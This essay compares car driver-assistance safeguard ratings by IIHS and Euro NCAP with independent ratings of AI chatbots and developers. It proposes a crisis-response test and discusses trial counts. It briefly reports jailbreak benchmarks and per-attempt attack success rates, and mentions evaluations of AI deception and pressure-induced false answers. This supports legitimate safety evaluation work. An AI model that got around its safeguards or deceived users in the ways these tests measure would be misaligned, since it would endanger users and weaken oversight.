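# Lessons from driver-assistance safeguard ratings for independent ratings of AI safeguards

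## How car-safeguard ratings work

A driver-assistance safeguard rating is a published grade for how well a car keeps its driver attentive while software steers. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, tests cars and publishes these grades. In Europe, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives new cars their star ratings, publishes a related grade that also covers the quality of the assistance.

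Other organizations have started to grade AI developers and AI products, mostly by reading what the companies publish and sometimes by testing. They face choices that car raters have already made and written down, such as how many tries a product gets and how far good marks in one area can offset bad marks in another. The car raters' rules on these points are specific enough that anyone can redo the arithmetic.

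### Partial automation and why it needs safeguards

Partial automation is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Its adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Its lane centering makes continuous small steering corrections to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Tesla sells the combination as Autopilot, General Motors as Super Cruise and Ford as BlueCruise. According to IIHS (2024), it was available on more than half of the new models on sale in 2023.

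The driver is the weak point of driver assistance. When IIHS (2022) announced its rating program, Alexandra Mueller, the scientist leading it, said that people find it harder to stay vigilant while waiting for a problem than while doing all the driving themselves. Drivers' minds wander even when they know the system's limits. Some drivers also misuse the systems on purpose, and documented cases include people watching videos or napping at highway speed. In a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot accelerated into the crash cushion at the end of a highway barrier. Federal investigators concluded that the driver was most likely distracted by a game on a phone.

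In the Mountain View crash, the car drove badly and the driver wasn't watching. A rating could address either problem, but the IIHS program covers only the second. IIHS states that its safeguard grades do not measure how well a system's cameras and radar detect obstacles. A car can therefore get the lowest grade despite steering well, or in principle the highest despite steering badly.

Raters can assess even the second question only indirectly. IIHS concedes that no sensor can tell whether a driver's mind is on the road. A car can check where the driver's eyes and head point and what the hands are doing, so a driver who looks ahead while thinking about something else would pass. The grade depends heavily on how well the car makes these checks.

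There is little evidence that partial automation by itself prevents enough crashes to make up for drivers' lapses of attention. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crash rates for Nissan Rogues in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, in a study IIHS summarized in July 2024. Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, had 62 percent fewer. But the apparent extra benefit was the same on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on, as on fast ones. The ProPILOT cars were also more likely to have decent headlights, and the gap between the groups was widest in the dark. Something other than the automation probably accounted for at least part of the difference.

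The cars were between five and eleven years old, so newer systems could be better, and the crash records did not show whether the automation was on. But IIHS had not changed its view by June 2026. Jessica Jermakian, the institute's senior vice president of vehicle research, said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that its data still showed no benefit from this type of technology. IIHS president David Harkey has compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats.

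### Safeguards in AI products, and two kinds of rating

A safeguard in an AI product is also a feature meant to prevent misuse or limit harm. A chatbot may refuse to help someone build a weapon. A separate filter may block an answer the model has already written, and the company may monitor usage and close accounts that show a pattern of abuse. These safeguards don't make the model more capable, just as a camera pointed at the driver doesn't improve a car's steering, so a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards are separate things to grade.

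A test-based rating depends on what the rater observed when it tried the product, while a disclosure-based rating depends on what the company has published or told the rater. An AI developer's disclosures include its safety framework (a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached) and the system card for each model, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

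The IIHS rating is based mostly on tests. IIHS engineers drive the car and film what happens, but they rely on the manufacturer's word for some items, including whether the car calls for help in an emergency and whether it then locks the driver out of the automation. If a system works only on certain mapped highways, the manufacturer also has to verify several results that IIHS would otherwise get from its own driving.

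### What IIHS does to the car

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (March 2024) describes the full procedure in 32 pages. Testers drive on flat, straight, well-marked roads in dry, daylight conditions, at the posted limit or, on a test track, at 45 mph. The car runs its latest available software. For the riskier tests, a second person sits in the passenger seat and watches the road.

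The props are cheap:

- black foil with a felt backing, to cover the camera that watches the driver;
- a baseball cap and a piece of cheesecloth, which the driver can see through but which hides the face from the camera;
- a foam block the size of a smartphone, to occupy the driver's hands;
- a five-pound ankle weight, to hang on the steering wheel so that it feels as if a hand were there.

Testers run nearly every test three times. Between most trials, the driver gets out, locks the car, unlocks it, gets back in and restarts it so that the system begins fresh. IIHS counts only the worst of the three trials. This is strict for a system that usually works, but three trials can still miss occasional failures. A safeguard that failed at random one time in ten would pass all three trials about 73 percent of the time.

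The results feed seven categories.

**Driver monitoring.** The tests check whether the system tracks the driver's eyes, head and hands. If the camera or the driver's face is covered at the start, the automation should either not switch on or start its alerts within 5 seconds of switching on. If the tester covers the camera or face during the drive, the alerts must start within 10 seconds. In other tests, the driver looks down at the center of the steering wheel, first with the eyes alone and then with the whole head, or holds the foam block in both hands, once without the ankle weight and once with it. The system has 15 seconds to react in each of these. A system that tracks eyes, head and hands gets a good grade, and the grade drops one level for each of the three that a system doesn't track.

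A system gets credit for tracking the driver's eyes or head only if it also passes both camera-covering tests and at least one of the two veiled-face tests. Even a camera that follows the driver's gaze perfectly gets no credit for eye or head tracking if a piece of foil can defeat it.

**Attention reminders.** The driver looks down, picks up the foam block with both hands and stays that way while the clock runs. For a good grade the system must meet two deadlines:

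- within 10 seconds, an alert in two modes at once, such as a chime and a light on the instrument panel;
- within 20 seconds, a third mode, such as a tug on the seat belt or a pulse of the brakes, or else the start of an emergency slowdown.

A system is rated acceptable if it gives a two-mode alert within 15 seconds and a stronger response within 30 seconds. It is rated marginal if it gives the two-mode alert within 15 seconds but no stronger response by 30 seconds, and poor if the two-mode alert takes longer than 15 seconds.

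**Emergency escalation.** The same trial continues to 35 seconds. By then, a car whose driver has ignored every alert must have begun slowing to a stop or to no more than 10 mph. The other two countermeasures are a call for help and a lockout that keeps the automation off until the driver restarts the car. A car with all three earns a good grade, and again each missing countermeasure lowers the grade by one level.

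**Automated lane change.** A car gets a good grade if it never changes lanes by itself, or if it does so only when the driver starts or confirms the maneuver with a deliberate act, such as using the turn signal. This category has no middle grade.

**Adaptive cruise control resume.** After a two-minute stop in traffic, the car should not start moving again without the driver's approval. It also should not start moving while the driver is looking down, unless the resume function times out within 10 seconds of stopping.

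**Cooperative steering.** The tester nudges the car toward one side of its lane, as a driver might to avoid a pothole, and holds it there for five seconds. Lane centering should stay on throughout. A system that switches off at every touch may teach drivers to keep their hands away. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* gives some evidence for this from a survey, in which people whose cars allow shared steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than records of what drivers did.

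**Safety features.** Six tests check that the automation works only when the seat belt is fastened and automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention are on. For each of these three conditions, testers try to switch the automation on when the condition isn't met, then try to unfasten the belt or turn off the feature during the drive. Passing all six tests earns a good grade, passing five an acceptable one, and passing four a marginal one.

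### From tests to a grade

Each category grade converts into demerits, or penalty points, and the total decides the overall grade.

| Category | Poor | Marginal | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Driver monitoring | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Attention reminders | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Emergency escalation | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Cooperative steering | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
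| Adaptive cruise control resume | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Automated lane change | 5 | – | – | 0 |
| **Total for the overall grade** | **over 49** | **30–49** | **10–29** | **0–9** |

A system is also rated poor overall, regardless of its sum, if it does not monitor the driver at all or if it gives no alerts.

Some categories count much more than others. A poor grade for safety features brings 50 demerits, enough to make a system poor overall even if it is perfect everywhere else. An acceptable grade in that category brings 10, so a system must pass all six safety-feature tests to be good overall. A poor grade in driver monitoring, attention reminders or emergency escalation limits the overall rating to marginal at best. But a system could fail lane change, cruise control resume and cooperative steering, receive 20 demerits in total, and still be rated acceptable.

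IIHS publishes these weights but does not show how it arrived at them. Crash research suggests a reason for the heaviest one. Automatic emergency braking has a record of preventing crashes and partial automation does not, so using partial automation with emergency braking off is a bad trade. Setting that weight at 50 is still a judgment, and it decided the grade for two systems in the first round.

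### The first round

IIHS published the results on March 12, 2024, in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Of 14 systems from nine makers, it rated one acceptable, two marginal, 11 poor and none good. IIHS President David Harkey called the results worrying, given how fast cars with these systems were reaching the roads.

IIHS lists the grade for every category but not the totals. Adding up the demerits gives these:

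| System | Demerits from safety features | Demerits from the other six categories | Total | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | 0 | 21 | 21 | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | 10 | 35 | 45 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | 0 | 46 | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Poor |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | 10 | 55 | 65 | Poor |
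| Ford Adaptive Cruise Control with Lane Centering | 50 | 20 | 70 | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | 50 | 23 | 73 | Poor |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Distance Assist | 50 | 50 | 100 | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | 50 | 60 | 110 | Poor |
| Lexus Dynamic Radar Cruise Control | 30 | 90 | 120 | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | 50 | 75 | 125 | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | 50 | 80 | 130 | Poor |
| Genesis Smart Cruise Control | 50 | 90 | 140 | Poor |
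| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | 50 | 93 | 143 | Poor |

Lexus Teammate, the winner, lost 15 points for marginal driver monitoring, 5 for having only two of the three emergency countermeasures and 1 for how its cruise control resumes. Its reminders were quick, with audible and visual alerts 4 seconds after the tester looked away and held the block, and it began to slow the car after 16 seconds.

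GM Super Cruise received its 46 demerits for very different reasons. It was the only system with all three emergency countermeasures, and its reminders and safety features were good. But it received 30 demerits for poor driver monitoring, 10 for switching off lane centering when the driver steered, 5 for changing lanes without the driver's confirmation, and 1 for how its cruise control resumed. Four more demerits would have made its overall rating poor.

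Nissan's hands-free ProPILOT Assist 2.0 received 30 penalty points for poor driver monitoring, 15 for marginal emergency escalation and 5 for acceptable reminders. Its total of 50 was one point above the maximum for a marginal rating, so it was rated poor. Improving by one grade in any of those categories would have made it marginal. The Nissan Ariya is also available with the hands-on Navi-link version, which scored 45 and was rated marginal. A buyer comparing the two sees different grades for systems five points apart, while the poor grade covers scores from 50 to 143.

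The Ford results are the oddest. BlueCruise tied with Ford's other system for the best driver monitoring in the round, and it had good attention reminders. It received 5 demerits for monitoring, 15 for emergency escalation, 3 for cruise control resume and 50 for safety features. Without the safety-features demerits, its total would have been 23, placing it beside Lexus Teammate. The two Ford systems are the only ones in the table that would have avoided a poor rating without that category, since the other six that failed it had at least 50 demerits from other categories. Someone who mainly wants to know which car detects a driver looking at a phone would learn more from the category grades than from the overall grade.

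IIHS pointed out that at least one system did well in every category, although the best grade any of the 14 systems got for driver monitoring was "acceptable". A hypothetical car with the best result from each category would still have just 5 demerits and a "good" overall grade. IIHS took this as a sign that the fixes already existed, some of them as simple as a software update, and it expected rapid improvement.

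It is hard to tell from the ratings whether the improvement came, because there does not seem to have been a second round. IIHS's ratings page still listed only the original 14 systems in January 2026, and no later grades had appeared by December 2026. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), published in September, gives results for seven recently tested vehicles, including a redesigned Tesla Model Y. It has no column for partial automation, which plays no part in the awards. The ratings page lists one requirement that is not in the 2024 protocol, that the automation must not work above 80 mph. This may mean that a revised test is coming.

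The published grades are for old software. The Tesla systems, for example, ran version 2023.7.10, which predates Tesla's December 2023 recall. Each grade applies to one car model with one software version, and carmakers can change the software after the sale.

### Euro NCAP's grade

Euro NCAP has evaluated driver-assistance systems since 2018, according to its *Assisted Driving gradings*. It scores both how well a system drives and how well it keeps the driver engaged, then uses the lower score.

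The current rules are in Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026), which gives each car three scores out of 100:

- *Vehicle Assistance* covers how well the car controls speed, follows traffic and steers.
- *Driver Engagement* covers driver monitoring and shared steering, and also how clearly the car displays what it is doing and what the company tells buyers about the system.
- *Safety Backup* covers what happens when a sensor fails, when the driver falls asleep or stops responding, or when a collision is near.

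The first two combine into a score called Assistance Competence, which is simply the smaller of them. The grade then depends on a sum out of 200:

Total = min(Vehicle Assistance, Driver Engagement) + Safety Backup

A total of 160 earns Very Good, 140 Good, 120 Moderate and 100 Entry. Suppose a car scores 90 for assistance and 50 for engagement. Its Assistance Competence is 50, and better steering would not raise it until the company did more to keep the driver involved. This rule is based on the idea that the more a car does, the more it must do to hold the driver's attention. IIHS has no equivalent rule because it does not rate driving quality.

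Ten of the engagement points depend on the product's name. A name with some form of "assist" earns all 10, a neutral name earns 5, and a name that suggests more automation than the car has, such as one with "auto" or "pilot", earns none. Advertising and the owner's handbook are worth 5 points each. These parts of the grade come from reading documents. For driver monitoring, the manufacturer submits a dossier with a predicted score and the laboratory spot-checks the claims, so the grade mixes disclosure with testing somewhat more than the IIHS grade does.

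Taking the minimum penalizes lopsided cars only within Assistance Competence, the first half of the sum. Safety Backup is added to that, so a high score there can offset a low score for Assistance Competence. In the round that Euro NCAP published in June 2025, under an earlier version of the rules, the Volvo EX30 scored 62 percent for Assistance Competence and 72 percent for Safety Backup, according to CarsGuide. Its total of 134 points earned a Moderate grade. The Tesla Model S got the same grade with 30 percent for Assistance Competence, according to Carscoops. Under the thresholds above, it would have needed at least 90 percent for Safety Backup. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) singled out both the Tesla and the Volvo for criticism, but their shared grade doesn't show how far apart they were on Assistance Competence.

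Euro NCAP publishes these grades separately from its star ratings, but the 2026 rules add one link between them. If a car offers assisted driving and earns less than half the available points for either driver monitoring or shared steering in the assisted-driving assessment, it gets no points in the driver-monitoring part of its star rating.

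## The view that AI products should be tested like cars

IIHS can test whether a car detects a distracted driver without relying on the carmaker's word. An engineer covers the camera with foil and times the alert. Some people who want AI rated think raters should test chatbots the same way, by using the product customers get and grading what it does.

### The case for outside tests

Testing AI products like cars is attractive mainly because the rater doesn't have to trust the maker. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of more than 125 organizations, builds AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the international body that monitors the financial system, argues that evidence is more credible when the seller didn't produce it. A neutral tester can also spread the cost of realistic tests that no single buyer could afford.

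Developers' own reports often give little detail. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored how much detail evaluations gave on bias, privacy and five other social impacts, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough to interpret the result). Reports that developers published averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap is probably because someone who publishes a study of bias will describe it at length, while a developer's release report has many other things to cover. The scores also don't measure how good the evaluations were.

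Outside tests also make results comparable. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time. Even government testing has not always helped buyers compare models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published results for five language models without naming them.

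The last argument for this view is that a failed test shows the company what to fix. When IIHS finds that a car's automation works with the seat belt unfastened, the carmaker knows what to change. With AI, the fix is less clear. A former US official writing in Tech Policy Press compares today's AI tests to checking a silicon wafer at the end of the production line, which shows only that the wafer failed. Measuring after each step would show where it failed. A harmful answer could come from the model's training, a weak filter or badly written instructions, and an outsider who sees only the answer can't tell which.

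MLCommons cites the New Car Assessment Program as its precedent. It says the share of cars with five stars in one large market rose from almost nothing to more than 86 percent over several decades. But that share would also have risen if carmakers had mostly learned to pass the test rather than to make safer cars.

### Frazier's consortium

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier set out an early version of this idea in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (2023). He proposed a body modeled on IIHS that would keep testing AI models and share the results with regulators and the public. His starting point was that AI companies knew far more about their models than anyone who might regulate them. OpenAI, for instance, had released ChatGPT without useful details of its design, training data or computing power.

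Car safety once had the same problem. In Frazier's account, academic research on crash injuries was specific enough that carmakers quickly added safety door latches, though no law required them to. Insurers saw that the method worked and founded IIHS in 1959 to do it on a larger scale. Frazier drew three lessons from what followed:

- **Testing infrastructure.** IIHS kept changing its frontal crash tests as carmakers learned to do well on the old ones and as new features caused unexpected problems. An AI consortium would have to do the same.
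- **Expertise.** The staff must be able to foresee how a product will go wrong, which can be harder than building it. AI labs pay more and have better equipment, so a new consortium would have to compete on salary until it had a reputation like the Federal Reserve's.
- **Public trust.** IIHS had its own money and a record of challenging carmakers. When they advertised their 1972 models as safer, IIHS showed that the cars cost more to repair than the previous models after the same tests. That trust helped in the mid-1990s, when stories of seat belts causing injuries had carmakers and regulators considering a retreat.

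The proposal is weakest on what to test. Frazier's main example of an existing benchmark was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that measures how well an AI system picks up new skills. That is closer to a test of a car's top speed than to a crash test. Frazier also conceded that car crashes are immediate and visible and have known causes, while some AI harms might build up over years and puzzle even experts.

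The next month, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which Frazier co-wrote, proposed an international version of Frazier's idea. Frazier (2024) went further in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, arguing that regulation should give way to research while the technology was so young. In 2026, several organizations do parts of the job Frazier described, each with its own tests.

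### The tests that exist in 2026

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark for chatbots, is the closest thing to a car rating because it gives named products a grade in words. MLCommons has 12,000 private prompts for the official test in each language and another 12,000 public ones for practice. Each prompt is a single message from an invented user who is malicious or vulnerable but has no special expertise. Evaluator software checks whether the chatbot's reply breaks written rules on 12 hazards, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice.

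The grade is based on how the chatbot compares with a reference that MLCommons builds from the two safest small models that anyone can download. The last column below lists the percentage grade boundaries from a related test, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

| Grade | Rule-breaking replies compared with the reference | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Above 46.3% |
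| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Excellent | Fixed goal, whatever the reference does | Below 0.1% |

These boundaries imply that the reference broke the rules in about 15 percent of replies. A chatbot on that scale could break them in one reply out of five and still be rated "Good". MLCommons acknowledges that a good grade means low risk relative to other models, not an absence of risk. IIHS instead set fixed requirements, so it could rate most systems poor at once.

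MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English-language grades for 15 systems, all built on models from 2024. Four were Very Good, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and eight were Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two were Fair, one was Poor and none was Excellent. Both Fair systems were Mistral's, and they rose to Good when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their output. So an outside rater can sometimes identify a fix if it can test the product with and without one of its parts.

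The jailbreak test measures how well those refusals survive deliberate attempts to get around them. Its baseline is 1,200 of the public prompts. Of 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack than in ordinary use, and five of those fell from Good to Poor. None scored above Good. Buyers can't act on these results because MLCommons withheld the systems' names. It also keeps the attacks secret and says its evaluator's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced plans for a simple public risk label and for a service with private benchmarks, which developers could use for practice and for official results.

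Scores on HELM Safety, a benchmark that Stanford researchers launched in 2024, show why Frazier wanted tests to keep changing. The benchmark combines five sets of test questions and is one input to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, so the test no longer does much to distinguish between them.

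The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, combines six tests into a Risk Index that runs from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth. Both models are now a year old.

Only two of the six tests measure safeguards against misuse, by checking whether the model refuses dangerous virology questions and whether it resists jailbreaks. The others cover overconfidence on academic questions, giving false answers under pressure, deception in text-based scenarios and harmful acts in text adventure games. The index is a plain average, so a model that improved by 30 points on overconfidence and got 30 points worse on jailbreaks would keep the same score. The car raters use heavy penalties and minimum rules to limit that kind of offsetting.

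The newest index also penalizes models for refusing harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduced a Safety Index that combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which counts for more, and the share of harmless ones that it answers. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context.

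The index also tests closed and downloadable models differently. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, but it runs downloadable models on its own machines without any safety filter, since a determined attacker would do the same. The results for downloadable models fairly represent what an attacker faces, but they are a poor guide for a business that plans to run such a model behind a filter.

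Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, publishes failure rates instead of grades. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks with private test items. Two of them measure how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
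| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are low rates for one attempt, but an attacker can make many. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts at a 1.4 percent success rate would give about an even chance of at least one success. They aren't independent, since attackers learn from failure and some attacks never work on a given model. A company might also close the account before the fiftieth try, and a per-attempt rate doesn't measure that safeguard.

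FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) addresses the same problem by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. In July, it ranked four leading models by that cost. A cost is easier to interpret than a relative grade because a buyer can ask who would be willing to pay it.

### A car test for a chatbot in a crisis

AILuminate's suicide and self-harm category covers only replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, so a chatbot that ignored a user's distress and changed the subject would pass. IIHS, by contrast, tests whether a car responds when the driver stops paying attention. Its attention-reminder test could be adapted for a chatbot roughly as follows.

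| Part of the test | In the car | In the chatbot | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The driver looks down and picks up a foam block | The user states an intention to die, or only hints at it | Clinicians must define which messages count |
| Deadline | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds | An offer of crisis support in the first reply to a clear statement, or by the second reply to a hint | Replies replace seconds |
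| Escalation | A third kind of alert within 20 seconds | A direct question about immediate danger, then an offer to connect the user with a person | "Stronger" needs a written definition |
| Lockout | The automation stays off until the driver restarts the car | No information about methods for the rest of the conversation | The lock applies to the topic, not the user |
| Call for help | The car contacts someone | The company alerts a person the user has chosen | Consent and false alarms become part of the test |
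| Attempts to defeat it | Foil, cheesecloth, an ankle weight | A claim that it's all for a novel, a switch of language | Little |
| Fresh start | The driver locks and restarts the car | A new account with no stored memory | Some trials must start deep in a conversation |
| Scoring | The worst of three trials counts | A failure rate over many trials | The number of trials and the rule |

The deadline is the easiest part of the driver-assistance ratings to adapt for AI. Seconds matter in a car because it keeps moving, covering 660 feet at 45 mph in the 10 seconds that IIHS allows for a good grade. A chatbot usually acts only when the user writes something, so it is more useful to count the replies it gives before it responds properly.

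The lockout is harder to apply to chatbots. A car can slow down and stop, which is fairly safe, but a chatbot that ends the conversation could leave a person in danger with nobody to talk to. A chatbot that copied the car's lockout exactly might therefore deserve a worse grade. The rater would want the chatbot to keep talking while still refusing to give dangerous details, even if the user later says the question was hypothetical.

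Starting each test in a new conversation could also miss some failures. A chatbot might respond well to a clear statement in the first message and badly to the same words after 200 messages of sympathetic chat. AILuminate wouldn't detect that because it tests only single messages. The rater would have to test the same statement at several points in a conversation and report the results for each point separately.

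A video of a dashboard shows whether a car's warning light came on, but deciding whether a chatbot passed takes judgment, because a grader has to tell a serious offer of help from a phone number tacked onto a list of travel tips. Two trained people would therefore need to grade a sample of replies and check how often they agree. They should also grade some harmless conversations, as Artificial Analysis does for refusals, because a chatbot that answered every sad message with a hotline number would meet all the deadlines and be close to useless.

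### Why three trials are not enough

Three trials work fairly well for a car because its reminders are largely repeatable. If a system gives its first alert after 4 seconds on one run, it will probably take about as long on the next. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same message can get a good reply on one try and a bad one on another.

Suppose a chatbot mishandles one crisis conversation in a thousand. If the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* of them without a failure is 0.999^*n*. The last column below shows the highest true failure rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

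| Trials, all passed | Chance that the one-in-a-thousand chatbot passes them all | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.7% | 63% |
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 12,000 | Under 0.001% | 0.025% |

The rater would learn almost nothing about this chatbot from three clean trials. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the rater could not even rule out that the chatbot fails more often than it succeeds. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean trials. Even at a rate of one in a thousand, the chatbot would fail about 100 people a year if 100,000 people in crisis wrote to it.

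The same arithmetic limits AILuminate. Its 12,000 private prompts are plenty to measure an overall failure rate near 0.1 percent, the threshold for an Excellent grade. But MLCommons also grades each of the 12 hazards. If it splits the prompts evenly, each hazard gets about 1,000, and a system with no failures on suicide and self-harm could still have a true failure rate three times the Excellent threshold.

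The rater has to set an acceptable failure rate, and perhaps a separate rule for the worst kind of failure, such as encouraging a user to go ahead. If the rater ran more trials but still scored each product by its worst one, every product would be rated poor given enough trials. Over 3,000 trials, a chatbot with a one-in-a-thousand failure rate would fail at least once about 95 percent of the time, and one that was ten times safer would still do so about 26 percent of the time.

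The 3,000 trials also can't all use the same script. Repeating one conversation would precisely measure how the chatbot responds to it, but would show little about how it responds to users who express themselves differently. The rater needs thousands of varied conversations, and probably software to grade them. If that software wrongly flagged 1 percent of good replies, it would produce about 30 false alarms for every 3 real failures. People could recheck those 33 replies in an afternoon, but they would not find the failures the software had missed.

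Testers can make enough attempts to find fairly rare failures. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, or about 219,000 attempts per model. They succeeded 2.8 percent of the time. With that many attempts, a one-in-a-thousand failure would turn up about 200 times per model. But the contestants were trying to make the models fail, so their success rate doesn't measure how often a model fails an ordinary person in distress.

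The rater would also have to repeat the work whenever the developer changed the model. The IIHS grades have no expiry date, but in its letter on financial services, MLCommons recommends labeling each result with the version tested and an expiry date.

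## The view that developers should be graded on what they disclose

People who favor disclosure-based ratings think a company's internal practices matter at least as much as how its product behaves. These practices include who could have delayed a chatbot's release, how the company handles models it hasn't released, and whether an engineer who noticed a problem could safely report it. With enough trials, an outside tester can estimate how often the chatbot mishandles a crisis, but testing can't reveal these practices. Outsiders learn about them mostly from what companies publish or say when asked.

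### What a product test can't show

One example is the power to stop a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews test results and recommends what to do next, but OpenAI's leaders can override it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommends ending the leaders' power to override the group. The institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. A tester might find both companies' chatbots equally well behaved, but the rules about who can stop a release would matter if a safety test went badly when a competitor was about to launch.

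Companies also use new models internally before customers can buy them. Of the nine companies in the index, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to this internal use. It said that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. A rater who waits for the finished product starts even later than those testers.

The same is true of policies for staff who want to raise concerns. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and talking to a chatbot would not reveal whether its maker had one.

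Accountants make a similar distinction. An audit checks a company's records against what the company did, while a broader "assurance" review also looks at how the company produces the records. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue that reviewers of AI need to look at both process and results because each is incomplete on its own. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. They treat it as widely accepted that a good process causes good results, and did not try to show it. The case for grading disclosure depends on the same premise, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it for AI developers.

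Supporters also hope grades will make companies more open. A company that publishes nothing gets a low grade, so it has a reason to publish more. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to make safety practices visible and comparable so that companies will improve them to protect their reputations.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, is the institute's fourth. It grades Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Institute staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains.

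| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, user privacy, response to serious incidents |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
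| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to the model, incident reports, positions on safety laws |

Most of the evidence comes from company documents, but four of the current-harms indicators are benchmark results, including HELM Safety, and staff also used news reports and lawsuits. The index is therefore a disclosure-based rating that includes some test results.

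To fill gaps, the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on April 20. Nearly half the questions were about whistleblowing, and others covered outside testing and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Answering the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company that doesn't answer can lose credit for that as well as for the missing facts.

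Seven outside experts then graded the evidence. They included machine learning professors such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, specialists in governance, and the founder of a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each graded only the domains within their expertise, giving every company a letter from A to F against a written standard.

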